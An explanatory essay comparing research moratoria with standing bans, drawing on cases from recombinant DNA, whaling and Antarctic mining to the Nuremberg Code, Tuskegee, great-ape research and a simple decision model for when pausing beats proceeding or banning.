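# Moratoria and permanent bans on dangerous research: which harms justify a pause and which a standing prohibition

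## What is the difference between a moratorium and a ban?

A moratorium, or pause, is a halt to an activity that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A standing ban has no end date or condition and lasts until someone repeals it. Scientists, funders and governments have used both against research they thought dangerous or wrong. In the 1970s, molecular biologists stopped doing certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, while experts worked out safety guidelines. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan, 1997) treats that halt as the classic example of a true moratorium. Germany, by contrast, made it a crime to change human DNA in ways that children inherit, and set no date to review the law.

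The same choice has since arisen in artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. It is harder than it looks to tell whether its signatories want a pause or a ban, partly because of the wording.

### Definitions and labels

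"Moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant an imperial edict that let a debtor pay late. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve modern cases, from nuclear testing to human cloning, and defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. The paper places it between consent and prohibition. A full ban may follow, or the work may resume, with or without new controls.

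Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, give a stricter definition, under which a moratorium suspends an activity that would otherwise be permitted. It lasts either for a fixed term, usually with a clause allowing an extension, or until a specified event, and whoever proposes it must name that event and defend the choice. A "permanent moratorium" is therefore a contradiction in terms. Herzog and Parson require only that the halt be provisional, even if nobody has specified how it ends. The stricter definition is more useful because a halt with no stated ending gives researchers nothing to work towards. However, it is a rule about how people should use the word, and many people ignore it.

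Cook-Deegan found that "moratorium" sometimes meant "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His main example is American federal money for research on embryos and fetuses. Congress put the restrictions into laws that authorised or funded the National Institutes of Health for limited periods. The restrictions were therefore formally temporary and had, in effect, a sunset clause, meaning they would lapse on a set date unless Congress renewed them. He writes that the intent was clearly to ban federal funding permanently, and that legislators knew private centres would continue the same research.

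People also avoid the word "moratorium" for prohibitions that are meant to be temporary. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, in The Hastings Center's *Why Avoid the “M-Word” in Human Genome Editing?*, lists four signatories of a 2015 summit statement, including the biologists David Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, who supported a temporary prohibition on heritable genome editing but objected to calling it a moratorium. Baltimore said the summit statements had deliberately avoided the term because people associate it with very firm rules. Coverage of the superintelligence statement has also been inconsistent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* discussed it under a heading about a "Superintelligence Moratorium", while Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used "ban" in its headline.

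Some opponents of pauses see no meaningful difference between a moratorium and a ban. CAMR's *Why a MORATORIUM on SCNT/Human Therapeutic Cloning Equals a BAN* (2001), a lobbying sheet defending cloning techniques for medical research, argues that patients may die while they wait and that scientists will stay away from a field under suspicion. A pause is as bad as a ban for a patient whose disease will kill before the pause ends, but not for someone who falls ill ten years later. The recombinant DNA halt is a counterexample to the claim about scientists, since by Herzog and Parson's account that research flourished under the guidelines that followed.

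### What ends a halt

Whatever a halt is called, how long it is likely to last depends on whether it has an end date, whether it has an exit condition (a finding, event or decision that ends it), who decides, what happens if nobody acts, and who has to prove what.

The simplest way to limit a moratorium is to set an end date. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* reports that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council decided there should be no clinical trials of animal cell therapies in the country for five years. On that wording, extending the halt past the fifth year would have required a new decision.

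In 2014 the US government paused funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. The pause had a condition for ending but no end date. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it was to last until a broad deliberative process led to a new federal policy. In the meantime, the head of a funding agency could exempt a project by finding it "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Only the government's own adoption of a policy could end the pause, so no experiment or safety record would have been enough.

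Who makes a rule also affects how quickly it can change when something unforeseen comes up. The American advisory committee on recombinant DNA said it would not "at present" entertain proposals for inherited changes to human DNA. Cook-Deegan compares this policy with the German criminal statute, using the example of a procedure that researchers proposed in 1995. The nucleus of an egg from a woman with faulty mitochondria, cell structures that carry a few dozen genes of their own, would be moved into a donor's egg so that her child would not inherit the disease. The American committee could have lifted its restriction by announcement and reviewed the plan. In Germany the procedure was very likely a crime, and parliament would have had to change the law first. Cook-Deegan takes this as a warning against early bans, but someone who agrees with the German legislators about heritable changes would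 see the statute's rigidity as its purpose.

The default outcome if nobody acts can matter more than everything else in the text. Commercial whaling is the standard example, though it is an industry and not a line of research. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The wording, in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, requires the rule to be kept under review and its effects to be assessed by 1990, but sets no end date. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* says that members acted partly because the science was too uncertain to set limits and partly because they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

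Scientists spent over eight years on a method for setting safe catches, and the International Whaling Commission accepted it. Members had also agreed that an inspection scheme must be in place before whaling resumed, but they could not agree on one. Japan's 2005 proposal to lift the moratorium needed three quarters of the votes and got 23 in favour, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. Elizabeth Claire Alberts, in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026), reported that Grenada withdrew the latest attempt, a draft resolution, on the last day of a meeting in Hobart, leaving the 40-year-old moratorium intact. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* describes the result as a de facto ban. The catch limit stays at zero if members fail to agree, so those who oppose whaling only need to block a three-quarters majority.

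A halt can begin through inaction. American regulations barred federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the project. The board closed in 1980, after its budget had gone to a new presidential commission, and successive health secretaries did not replace it. Cook-Deegan points out that the government had in effect created a moratorium by failing to set up a body its own rules required.

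The wording of a restriction also affects who bears the burden of proof. Baylis contrasts two statements on heritable genome editing. The organisers of the 2015 summit wrote that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. A committee of the US National Academies wrote in 2017 that trials could begin if they met a list of conditions, which Baylis condenses to "permissible provided that". The two forms are logically equivalent when the conditions are the same, but they place the burden of proof on different people when the evidence is disputed. Under "unless and until", the prohibition stands while there is doubt, and the would-be experimenter has to resolve that doubt. Under "permissible provided that", the debate is about how to go ahead rather than whether to, and an objector has to show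 which safeguard is missing. The two statements also set different conditions, and by 2019 those who wanted a moratorium were complaining that the later statements had weakened the demand for social consensus.

### The conditional prohibition

Some rules fit neither definition. A conditional prohibition is a ban that names conditions for lifting it but sets no date. One example is the rule on mining in Antarctica. The Madrid Protocol of 1991, an environmental agreement among the states that govern the continent, forbids any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Herzog and Parson call this a fifty-year moratorium, while the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception. The terms of the agreement better support the Australian reading, because the ban continues after 2048 unless the states act to lift it. Only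 the procedure for lifting it changes that year. Until then, removing the ban requires the unanimous agreement of the governing states. Afterwards, any of them may ask for a review conference, where a majority can adopt a change, but the change takes effect only if three quarters of the governing states ratify it, including every state that held that status in 1991.

According to the notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*, the parties also cannot remove the prohibition unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force. But if a state proposes a mining regime and the amendment has not taken effect within three years, any party may withdraw from the protocol and start mining two years after that. Herzog and Parson trace this withdrawal provision to American pressure.

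A ban that can be lifted only after a condition is met differs only slightly from a moratorium with an exit condition. The 2014 virus pause was a moratorium that ended when its condition was met. A legal regime for Antarctic mining would only allow states to lift the ban, and they would still have to choose to do so. The superintelligence statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, likewise calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement sets no date and doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree. It is a call for a conditional prohibition, which neither "moratorium" nor "ban" fully describes.

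### Scope, legal force and reach

A halt of any length can cover a whole field of research, one step in the work, or only the use of the results. For instance, the moratorium on heritable genome editing that Eric Lander and colleagues called for in 2019 covered making gene-edited children but not laboratory research, as The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains. Drawing such lines is hard. Just Security's essay on solar radiation management, which means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it, argues that even a moratorium on deployment alone could scare people away from the research.

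Moratoria and bans also vary in legal force. The recombinant DNA halt was voluntary, the 2014 virus pause withheld funding, Germany used a statute, and the Antarctic states used a treaty. A rule may bind one laboratory, a city, or every country. In the 1970s, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a local moratorium on recombinant DNA research and then rescinded it.

These choices can be combined with any duration, so a permanent restriction need not be strict. The American restriction on embryo and fetal research lasted, with gaps, for most of the 23 years before Cook-Deegan wrote, but it applied only to federal money, and private clinics continued to perform in vitro fertilisation. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1988 that by withholding funds the government had given up its most direct means of steering the field. The recombinant DNA halt was short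 and was not backed by law, but scientists mostly complied with it.

### Three kinds of harm

One way to choose between a pause and a ban is to start from the harm that people fear. Harm in the act is a wrong that a researcher does to a research subject, whatever the study discovers. A doctor who injects a patient with an experimental drug without telling her has wronged her even if she recovers, because she never gave informed consent, the free agreement of someone who knows what the study involves. Such consent is the first principle of the Nuremberg Code, which was written after the Second World War.

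Bystander risk is the danger that ongoing research poses to people who are not its subjects. The Australian council stopped the animal-cell trials partly because viruses might pass from the animal tissue to the patient and from the patient to the wider community. Downstream harm comes later, from the use of what researchers find or make. For example, a government that acted on a computer model of sunlight-reflecting particles could seriously damage its neighbours' climate, even though the modelling itself injures nobody.

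The thesis to be tested is that harm done by the research itself calls for a standing ban, while uncertain downstream harm calls for a moratorium. This is plausible because study during a pause can reduce uncertainty, but no finding would make it acceptable to experiment on a person who has not agreed, so a moratorium on such experiments could have no exit condition. Risk to bystanders does not fit either category well, because they never agreed to it, yet better containment can reduce it.

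Herzog and Parson found a similar split in what campaigners want. People who fear poorly understood risks ask for time to assess them. People who think an activity is wrong in itself consider risk assessment irrelevant. They would prefer a full ban, but accept a moratorium when they lack the votes for a ban. This is evidence about motives, and doesn't show whether either group has chosen the right instrument. But five of the twelve cases Herzog and Parson studied, including whaling and cloning, mix more than one type of moratorium.

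A single project can involve all three harms, which is a reason to doubt the thesis. Suppose a team alters a virus to spread more easily and tests it on prisoners who have not consented. The experiment wrongs the prisoners immediately, the neighbours are in danger if the virus escapes, and the published method may help someone build a weapon. Real projects cannot always be split so that the part without consent is banned and the rest is paused. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy who had thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. He was subject to one set of rules that protected research subjects and another that protected the public from biological hazards. Cook-Deegan judged that the important questions were about the patients, that the hazard rules may mainly have weakened an already doubtful experiment,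 and that the case exposed "the pathologies of multiple parallel reviews".

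## Why is experimentation without consent banned for good?

The rule against experimenting on people without their consent is the clearest standing ban in research. None of the main documents that contain it sets an end date or a condition for lifting it. The rule took its modern form at the trial of a group of Nazi doctors.

### The Nuremberg Code

On 9 December 1946 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg began trying 23 Germans, 20 of them physicians, for murder and torture in experiments on concentration camp prisoners. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Doctors Trial*, the judges gave their verdict on 20 August 1947. They found 16 defendants guilty and sentenced seven to death. The judgment included ten principles for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code.

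The principles grew out of arguments in the courtroom, as Shuster explains in *Fifty Years Later* (1997). Defence lawyers said that the Allies had also run dangerous experiments on prisoners, and cited American malaria studies. They added that the German state had ordered the experiments to protect its airmen and soldiers, and that the good of the state came before that of the individual.

Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist testifying for the prosecution, agreed with the defence about the American malaria studies. He thought they were wrong too, because prisoners could not be true volunteers. This was awkward for the prosecution, which turned to the American physiologist Andrew Ivy. Ivy testified that prisoners in a democracy could refuse without fear of punishment. He also rejected the argument from necessity, saying that nobody could justify killing five people to save five hundred.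 But he admitted that no written principles of research had existed anywhere before December 1946, and that the American Medical Association had drawn up its own for the trial. The written consent rule was therefore new, and the prosecution's own experts disagreed about whether prisoners could consent freely.

The first principle of *The Nuremberg Code* makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, be free from force, fraud, deceit and duress, and know the purpose, methods and foreseeable hazards of the experiment. The judges also gave subjects the right to leave the experiment, which neither of the prosecution's medical advisers had proposed. According to Shuster, no country had adopted the whole Code as law fifty years later, but the consent requirement had spread into treaties and national regulations.

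### Tuskegee and Guatemala

American government researchers broke the same rule before, during and after the trial. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study in Alabama of how untreated syphilis affects men. The CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* lists 600 Black men as subjects, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments. The researchers did not infect the men, but they did not offer them penicillin when it became the standard treatment in the 1940s.

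Health officials running the Tuskegee syphilis study stopped others from treating the men in it. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) describes letters from 1941 and 1942 about subjects whom the army had rejected because of their blood tests. The officials gave the local draft board 256 names and asked it to leave those men off the list of draftees needing treatment, and the board agreed. In 1969 a committee made up largely of doctors reviewed the study for just over three hours and let it continue. The government ended it in 1972, after the Associated Press reported on it.

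Researchers in Guatemala deliberately infected people with syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid. The US Public Health Service worked with Guatemalan agencies on the studies from 1946 to 1948, a period that included the entire Nuremberg doctors' trial. The CDC (2010) found that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded them. *Presidential Commission found gross violations in Guatemalan studies* (2015) puts the number of people deliberately exposed at 1,308. Fewer than 700 people received any treatment, according to the University of Virginia (2011). The researchers ran diagnostic tests on nearly 5,500 people in all. A presidential commission counted 83 deaths, but one of its members said there was too little evidence to confirm that the procedures had caused them (Common Dreams, 2011).

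The Guatemala research can be judged without the possible unfairness of applying later standards. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues concluded in *"Ethically Impossible"* (2011) that the researchers had violated the medical ethics of their day as they themselves understood it. The Tuskegee panel, by contrast, acknowledged that it was looking back over forty years.

### A rule that governments may not suspend

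The consent rule entered international law through the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty in force since 1976. Article 7 forbids torture and also forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone who has not freely agreed to them. According to *Human Subject Research* (2018), the drafters included the ban on such experiments in response to the Nazi concentration camps.

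United Nations delegates disagreed about how far the ban on experimentation in Article 7 should reach. In the debate on the draft, Greece's delegate wanted it to cover only criminal experiments that amount to torture, and objected that a test of free consent would bring in others. At a later meeting, Iraq's delegate defended the words "without his free consent" as a guarantee, and explained that the drafters had chosen "experimentation" so that the article would not cover ordinary medical treatment. The final text kept the consent test, so even a painless experiment violates Article 7 if the subject never agreed to it.

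Article 4 of the treaty lets governments suspend some rights, such as freedom of movement, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it does not let them suspend Article 7. The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 20* (1992) adds that nothing can excuse a violation, including an order from a superior. The Nuremberg defendants' two main excuses, national need and state orders, would therefore fail under the treaty.

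### The argument for permanence

The argument from harm in the act to a standing ban has six steps:

1. A researcher who experiments on people without their agreement wrongs them.
2. The wrong is complete once the experiment takes place.
3. It does not depend on whether the experiment produces useful knowledge, or on whether the subject comes to physical harm.
4. No later finding can therefore remove it.
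5. A moratorium makes sense only if some finding or event could make the activity acceptable.
6. Since there is nothing to wait for, the prohibition should have no end date.

Jay Katz, a physician at Yale Law School, applied the second and third steps to Tuskegee. In *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*, he wrote that the study should be condemned mainly because the researchers had never fairly consulted the men, rather than because every man should have received treatment, which some might not have wanted. He called the long dispute over how well the available drugs worked "beside the point", because the men never learned that they had a choice.

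New findings can make a procedure safer, so that more people would agree to it, but they cannot make it true that a particular person agreed. The subject's later approval does little to justify the experiment either. A man who learns years later that he was in a secret trial may be glad of it and forgive the researchers, but they still made a decision that was his to make.

The sixth step is the weak point, because the argument shows that a moratorium is the wrong instrument but not that the ban should have no exceptions. A wrong can be complete and irreversible and still be smaller than the harm it prevents. Someone who would accept the deaths of five unwilling subjects to save five hundred patients can agree with the first five steps and still want an exception for large enough benefits. Ruling out that exception also requires Ivy's view that such a trade is never justified. The World Medical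 Association takes a similar position in its Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's main statement on research ethics, under which the search for knowledge can never come before the rights and interests of the individual participant.

A permanent ban can still allow exceptions. The six steps are a strong argument for giving the ban on experimentation without consent no end date. Whether it should also have no exceptions depends on a moral claim that people who judge rules by adding up benefits and harms will reject.

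### The argument from consequences

Those people may still want a strict ban, because researchers are poor judges of when to make an exception for themselves. For example, in 1950 a public health official named Wenger wrote that the Tuskegee study had contributed to the men's illnesses and shortened their lives. He concluded that the researchers owed it to the dead to make the study as good as possible. Twenty years later the assistant chief of the government's venereal disease branch wrote that nothing learned from the study would prevent, find or cure a single case of infectious syphilis, but it continued for another two years.

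Tuskegee is good evidence that researchers can continue a harmful study long after it has stopped being useful. It is weaker evidence about exceptions to the consent requirement in general, because it is famous for being so bad and its researchers never had to justify the study to an independent committee at the start.

Experimentation without consent also erodes trust in medicine. The Tuskegee men cooperated because they believed that doctors were treating them. If patients knew that any appointment might secretly be an experiment, some would avoid doctors altogether, and fewer would volunteer for honest trials.

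The two arguments usually lead to the same conclusion, but they diverge over a secret experiment that hurts nobody, produces a valuable treatment and is never discovered. In Katz's view, the researchers have wronged their subjects. According to the argument from consequences, the experiment itself did only good, so the objection has to be that a policy of allowing such experiments would have bad results.

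The Tuskegee panel found the study ethically unjustified because there was no evidence of informed consent. It separately found the study scientifically unsound, with results "disproportionately meager" compared with the risks. The CDC's timeline instead presents the meagre results as the reason the study was unethical. This matters because, by that reasoning, better results would have counted in the study's favour.

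The arguments also differ on how long a ban should last. If the rule is strict because institutions handle exceptions badly, better institutions would weaken the case for it. A country could in principle meet an exit condition by showing that its review committees approved only worthwhile exceptions and that patients still trusted their doctors, even if nobody expects that soon. The argument from consequences therefore supports a long ban that is open to review, while the argument from harm in the act gives no reason to schedule a review.

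### How absolute is the ban?

The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the latest revision of a 1964 text, forbids researchers to enrol anyone who is capable of informed consent but has not freely given it. Researchers must uphold the declaration's principles even in a public health emergency. But it permits several kinds of research on people who have not consented.

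Emergency research is one exception. Researchers who want to compare two treatments for patients who arrive unconscious must normally ask a legally authorised representative for consent. If they cannot find one and the research cannot wait, they may enrol the patient without consent, provided that the condition preventing consent is a necessary feature of the group they are studying. They must also have explained in advance why they need such patients, and an ethics committee must have approved the study. They must then seek consent to continue from the patient or a representative as soon as possible.

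The exception for emergency research on unconscious patients differs from the one the Nazi doctors wanted. The defence at Nuremberg appealed to a national emergency, and the doctors could have asked their subjects for consent because they were conscious. In the hospital case, the emergency is the patient's own. Even so, the exception is hard to reconcile with Article 7, which has no clause for unconscious patients. The Human Rights Committee considers that people who cannot give valid consent should not undergo any experiment that may damage their health, and an untested emergency treatment may do that.

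Research on children is a more common case. A parent or other representative can give permission, but that is not the child's own consent, so the declaration adds limits. The research must be likely to benefit the child or involve only minimal risk and burden. Researchers must also seek the agreement of a child who is able to give an opinion, and should respect a refusal.

Różyńska (2021) explains in *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* that until 2000, the World Medical Association's declaration permitted research on people unable to consent only if it was meant to treat them. The revision loosened a supposedly permanent rule to allow more research. She reports that some ethicists now consider the priority of the individual over science to be empty words, since researchers may expose people who cannot consent to risks that bring them no benefit. Różyńska disagrees,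 and argues that the principle still protects subjects from unacceptable risks and from being used merely as instruments. On her reading, it limits what researchers may do to such people but does not ban research on them.

Some exceptions cover people who could have been asked. Under the declaration, researchers may reuse stored data or tissue without consent if consent is "impossible or impracticable to obtain" and an ethics committee approves. American federal rules go further and let review boards waive consent for some studies that pose no more than minimal risk. In these cases the consent rule does give way to the needs of science. The usual defence is that the wrong is slight, as when a researcher counts diagnoses in thousands of old hospital records. That is less obvious in other settings, such as experiments on the users of AI systems.

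Deception studies are harder to defend. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory, but he was measuring whether they would obey orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The volunteers had agreed only to the memory study. The first principle of the Nuremberg Code rules out deceit and requires the subject to know the purpose of the experiment, so studies like Milgram's break it as written. Researchers can tell subjects the truth afterwards, but according to the second step of the argument, the wrong is already complete by then. Anyone who accepts deception in psychology has to say that some wrongs of this kind are small enough to be outweighed.

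The ban therefore has exceptions, but it is close to absolute for a physical experiment on a competent adult who refused consent or could have been asked for it. None of the exceptions above covers that case, which is the one the Nuremberg judges considered.

### What consent makes permissible

The ban on experimentation without consent restricts how research is done but doesn't rule out any topic. In the preamble to *The Nuremberg Code* (1947), the judges accepted that certain experiments on human beings, kept within "reasonably well-defined bounds", conform to medical ethics. The Tuskegee panel thought that a well-designed study of untreated syphilis might have been justified in 1932 if the subjects had fully understood what they were joining, because the drugs then available were highly toxic and their results uncertain.

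A permanent ban on experimentation without consent has been tolerable partly because researchers can usually look for willing subjects instead, so the ban closes off relatively little knowledge. Germany's ban on inherited genetic changes is different because parents' consent does not make the work lawful.

Some experiments are forbidden even when the subjects consent. The fifth principle of the Nuremberg Code bans experiments where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the experimenting physicians are also subjects. The sixth limits the risk to what the humanitarian importance of the problem can justify. Critics of risky virus research have since invoked this limit. The Declaration of Helsinki also requires the importance of the research to outweigh the risks and burdens to participants, even those who volunteered.

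A theory based only on consent does not easily explain these limits. They may protect volunteers from pressure, or from misjudging a danger that the researcher understands better. They may also reflect a belief that doctors should not kill or maim people for science even with permission. But they depend partly on facts about risk, which can change. An experiment that is too dangerous today may become acceptable when animal studies show how to make it safer, so the prohibition on it is more like a moratorium than the consent rule is.

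### Great apes

If subjects can never give informed consent, researchers cannot remedy the wrong by asking for it. Experiments on great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) raise this problem if apes are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake.

Regulators have traditionally judged animal experiments by weighing suffering against scientific benefit, while the rules for human subjects give more weight to rights. Arnason (2020), in *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's phrase for this contrast, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". The rules for great apes have been moving closer to those for people. Britain banned research on great apes in 1997, and a 2010 European Union directive prohibits their use except in very specific circumstances.

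In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine, which advises on health policy, recommended stricter standards for research on chimpanzees, but experiments that met them could still have gone ahead. The NIH responded in 2015 by ending all invasive use of chimpanzees. According to Aguilera, Perez Gomez and DeGrazia (2021), in *Should biomedical research with great apes be restricted?*, this virtually ended such research worldwide.

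A systematic review collected the published reasons for and against restricting invasive research on great apes, meaning research that may harm the animals and is not mainly for their benefit. Of the 60 articles it found, 25 argued for a total ban, 21 for partial restrictions and 14 against restrictions. The articles contained 110 distinct types of reason, 74 for restriction and 36 against. The table shows how often authors used reasons of each kind.

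| Kind of reason | Mentions for restriction | Mentions against |
|---|---|---|
| Moral standing | 103 | 1 |
| Science | 44 | 45 |
| Welfare | 22 | 10 |
| Public and expert attitudes | 24 | 0 |
| Conservation and retirement | 6 | 14 |
| Respect and rights | 15 | 0 |
| Financial costs | 10 | 3 |
| Law and legal status | 9 | 2 |
| Longer-term consequences | 5 | 2 |

Authors were evenly divided on the science, and events could change that dispute. For example, some opponents of restrictions argued that researchers might need chimpanzees to fight a new disease. If the only objection to experimenting on apes were that it has no scientific value today, a moratorium with regular reviews would be enough. The arguments from moral standing and rights do not depend on the state of medicine, so if they are correct, they support a permanent ban.

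The count does not show that they are correct. Aguilera and colleagues found potential conflicts of interest in 84% of the articles that favoured a total ban and in half of those that opposed restrictions. Only two of the 60 articles cited another in the set to argue with it. The argument about moral standing may have gone almost unanswered because it is strong, or because the two sides were not talking to each other.

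Thirteen of the articles that favoured partial restrictions proposed giving apes protections like those for vulnerable human subjects, such as infants. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, people who cannot consent may take part in research only if it is likely to benefit them or involves minimal risk and burden. Applied to apes, this rule would exclude harmful research that does not benefit the animal, however valuable it was to humans. With human subjects, researchers can often study the same question in consenting adults, but no ape can consent, so the rule would ban such experiments on apes entirely.

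Ape research also shows that new findings can support a ban on research that is harmful in itself, whereas a moratorium is based on the expectation that new findings may allow research to resume. Many authors based their case on evidence that apes have complex conscious experiences and sophisticated cognitive abilities. Such evidence can persuade people that an accepted practice was wrong all along.

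The legal instruments are less permanent than the moral argument. The NIH ended its programme by its own decision and could reverse that decision in the same way. In Britain, fifteen years after the ban began, Thew and colleagues urged the government, in the title of an article, to make the ban "permanent and legally binding".

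## When is waiting worth more than going ahead or stopping?

The usual case for pausing uncertain research is that people may know more later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper published the same year by the French economist Claude Henry were the first economic analyses of when that is a good enough reason to wait. They examined choices such as whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. They showed that delay has value, which economists call quasi-option value, when a mistake is irreversible and useful information will arrive in time for a later decision.

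### Irreversible choices

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. In each of two periods, someone must choose whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. Development is permanent, so developing now settles both periods. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in the second period, but everyone will know when that period starts. A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown value with its average and chooses at once. Someone who waits can choose after seeing the true value. The gain from waiting to learn is:

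E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The gain is never negative, because a person who has learned something can still make the choice they would have made without it. It also doesn't depend on the person disliking risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest whose value is uncertain. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, for instance because of genetic information in its species, waiting and then preserving it yields 320. If it turns out to be less valuable, waiting and then preserving it yields 60. Waiting and then clearing it for farming yields 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, committing to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average, but waiting is worth 230, because the owner can preserve it in the first case and clear it in the second.

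In this example, preserving the forest forever is like a standing ban, and waiting is like a moratorium. If waiting has no drawbacks of its own, it is never worse than preserving the forest forever, because the owner can still preserve it later. Any reason to prefer a ban to a moratorium must therefore come from something the example leaves out, such as the drawbacks of waiting or the activity being wrong in itself.

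Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where delaying action avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Medical research has the same problem, because some patients will die during a pause on work that might have saved them.

There is little evidence on how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to spend another year learning accounted for more than 75% of what people would pay, but the survey had only 158 respondents.

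### A model with numbers

The same reasoning applies to a research project. If the research is safe, it brings a benefit B. If it is unsafe, it causes an irreversible loss L. The probability that it is unsafe is p. A pause costs c and has a chance q of revealing the truth. The options are worth:

- **Going ahead:** G = (1 − p)B − pL
- **A ban:** 0
- **A pause:** −c + q(1 − p)B + (1 − q)max(0, G)

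The second term for the pause covers the case where the decision-maker learns whether the research is safe. The research then proceeds and yields B if it is safe, or stops and yields nothing if it is not. The last term covers the case where the decision-maker learns nothing from the pause and has to use the original odds to choose between going ahead and stopping.

The table uses B = 100, L = 1000 and c = 10.

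| Probability of harm (p) | Chance of learning (q) | Going ahead | Pause | Ban | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 45 | 60 | 0 | Pause |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 45 | 40 | 0 | Go ahead |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | −65 | 32.5 | 0 | Pause |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | −65 | −1.5 | 0 | Ban |

When the probability of harm is 5%, the research is worth doing even if nobody learns more about the risk. The only advantage of pausing over going ahead is that a pause can catch hazards, so it is worthwhile if qpL is greater than c. With these numbers, the chance of learning, q, has to be above 20%.

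When the probability of harm is 15%, going ahead loses 65 on average, so a pause should be compared with a ban. The pause is useful here because it may allow good research that a ban would have stopped. It is better than a ban if q(1 − p)B is greater than c, which requires the chance of learning, q, to be above about 12%.

If a pause has an even chance of revealing whether the research is harmful, it is the best option for any probability of harm between 2% and 80%. If that chance is one in ten, a pause is never the best option. Going ahead is better if the probability of harm is below one in eleven, and a ban is better if it is higher. A moratorium is therefore justified only if the harm is uncertain and there is reason to expect that a pause will resolve the uncertainty. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this kind of precaution as paying a premium to freeze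 the status quo while new information comes in.

The formula covers only one pause. If nothing is learned during the first pause and a second has the same prospects, the second is worth taking for the same reason, and so is a third. But a failed pause is some evidence that the question is hard, so the estimate of q should usually fall after each failure.

Assume first that the verdict at the end of a pause is always right. Once the loss L is large enough to rule out going ahead, making it larger does not affect the choice between a pause and a ban, because the pause would stop the research if it were unsafe. The size of L does matter if researchers sometimes clear dangerous work by mistake. In the third row of the table, where L is a thousand, a pause is still better than a ban unless they clear more than about 43% of the hazards on which they reach a verdict. If L is a million, clearing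 one in about 2,300 is enough to make the ban better. When the feared loss is enormous, the choice between a pause and a ban therefore depends heavily on how far people trust the tests and whoever will decide that the pause can end.

### When safe research is still wrong

So far the model has assumed that there is nothing wrong with the research if it is safe. If researchers also wrong their subjects whatever the outcome, and that wrong is valued at W = 120, safe research is worth 100 − 120 = −20, and unsafe research is worth far less. Even proof of safety would not make the work worthwhile, so a pause loses 10 and gains nothing. A ban is the best option for every value of q. This agrees with the moral argument against experiments without consent, in which no later finding can remove the wrong.

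But the result depends on W being larger than B. If W were 60, safe research would be worth 40. With a 5% probability of harm and an even chance of learning, going ahead would be worth −15 and pausing would be worth 9, so a pause would be best even though the research wrongs its subjects. The original W of 120 would no longer be decisive if scientists discovered that the benefit was 200. In this kind of calculation, harm in the act supports a standing ban only if it outweighs the most that the research could achieve, and estimates of that maximum can change.

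Someone who thinks the wrong is absolutely forbidden will reject the calculation even when it recommends a ban. Setting W at 120 implies that a benefit of 121 would justify experimenting on people against their will, which they deny. Making W infinite would avoid that implication but would stop all medical research, because even an honest trial carries a tiny risk that a volunteer has misunderstood the consent form, and an infinite penalty multiplied by a tiny risk is still infinite.

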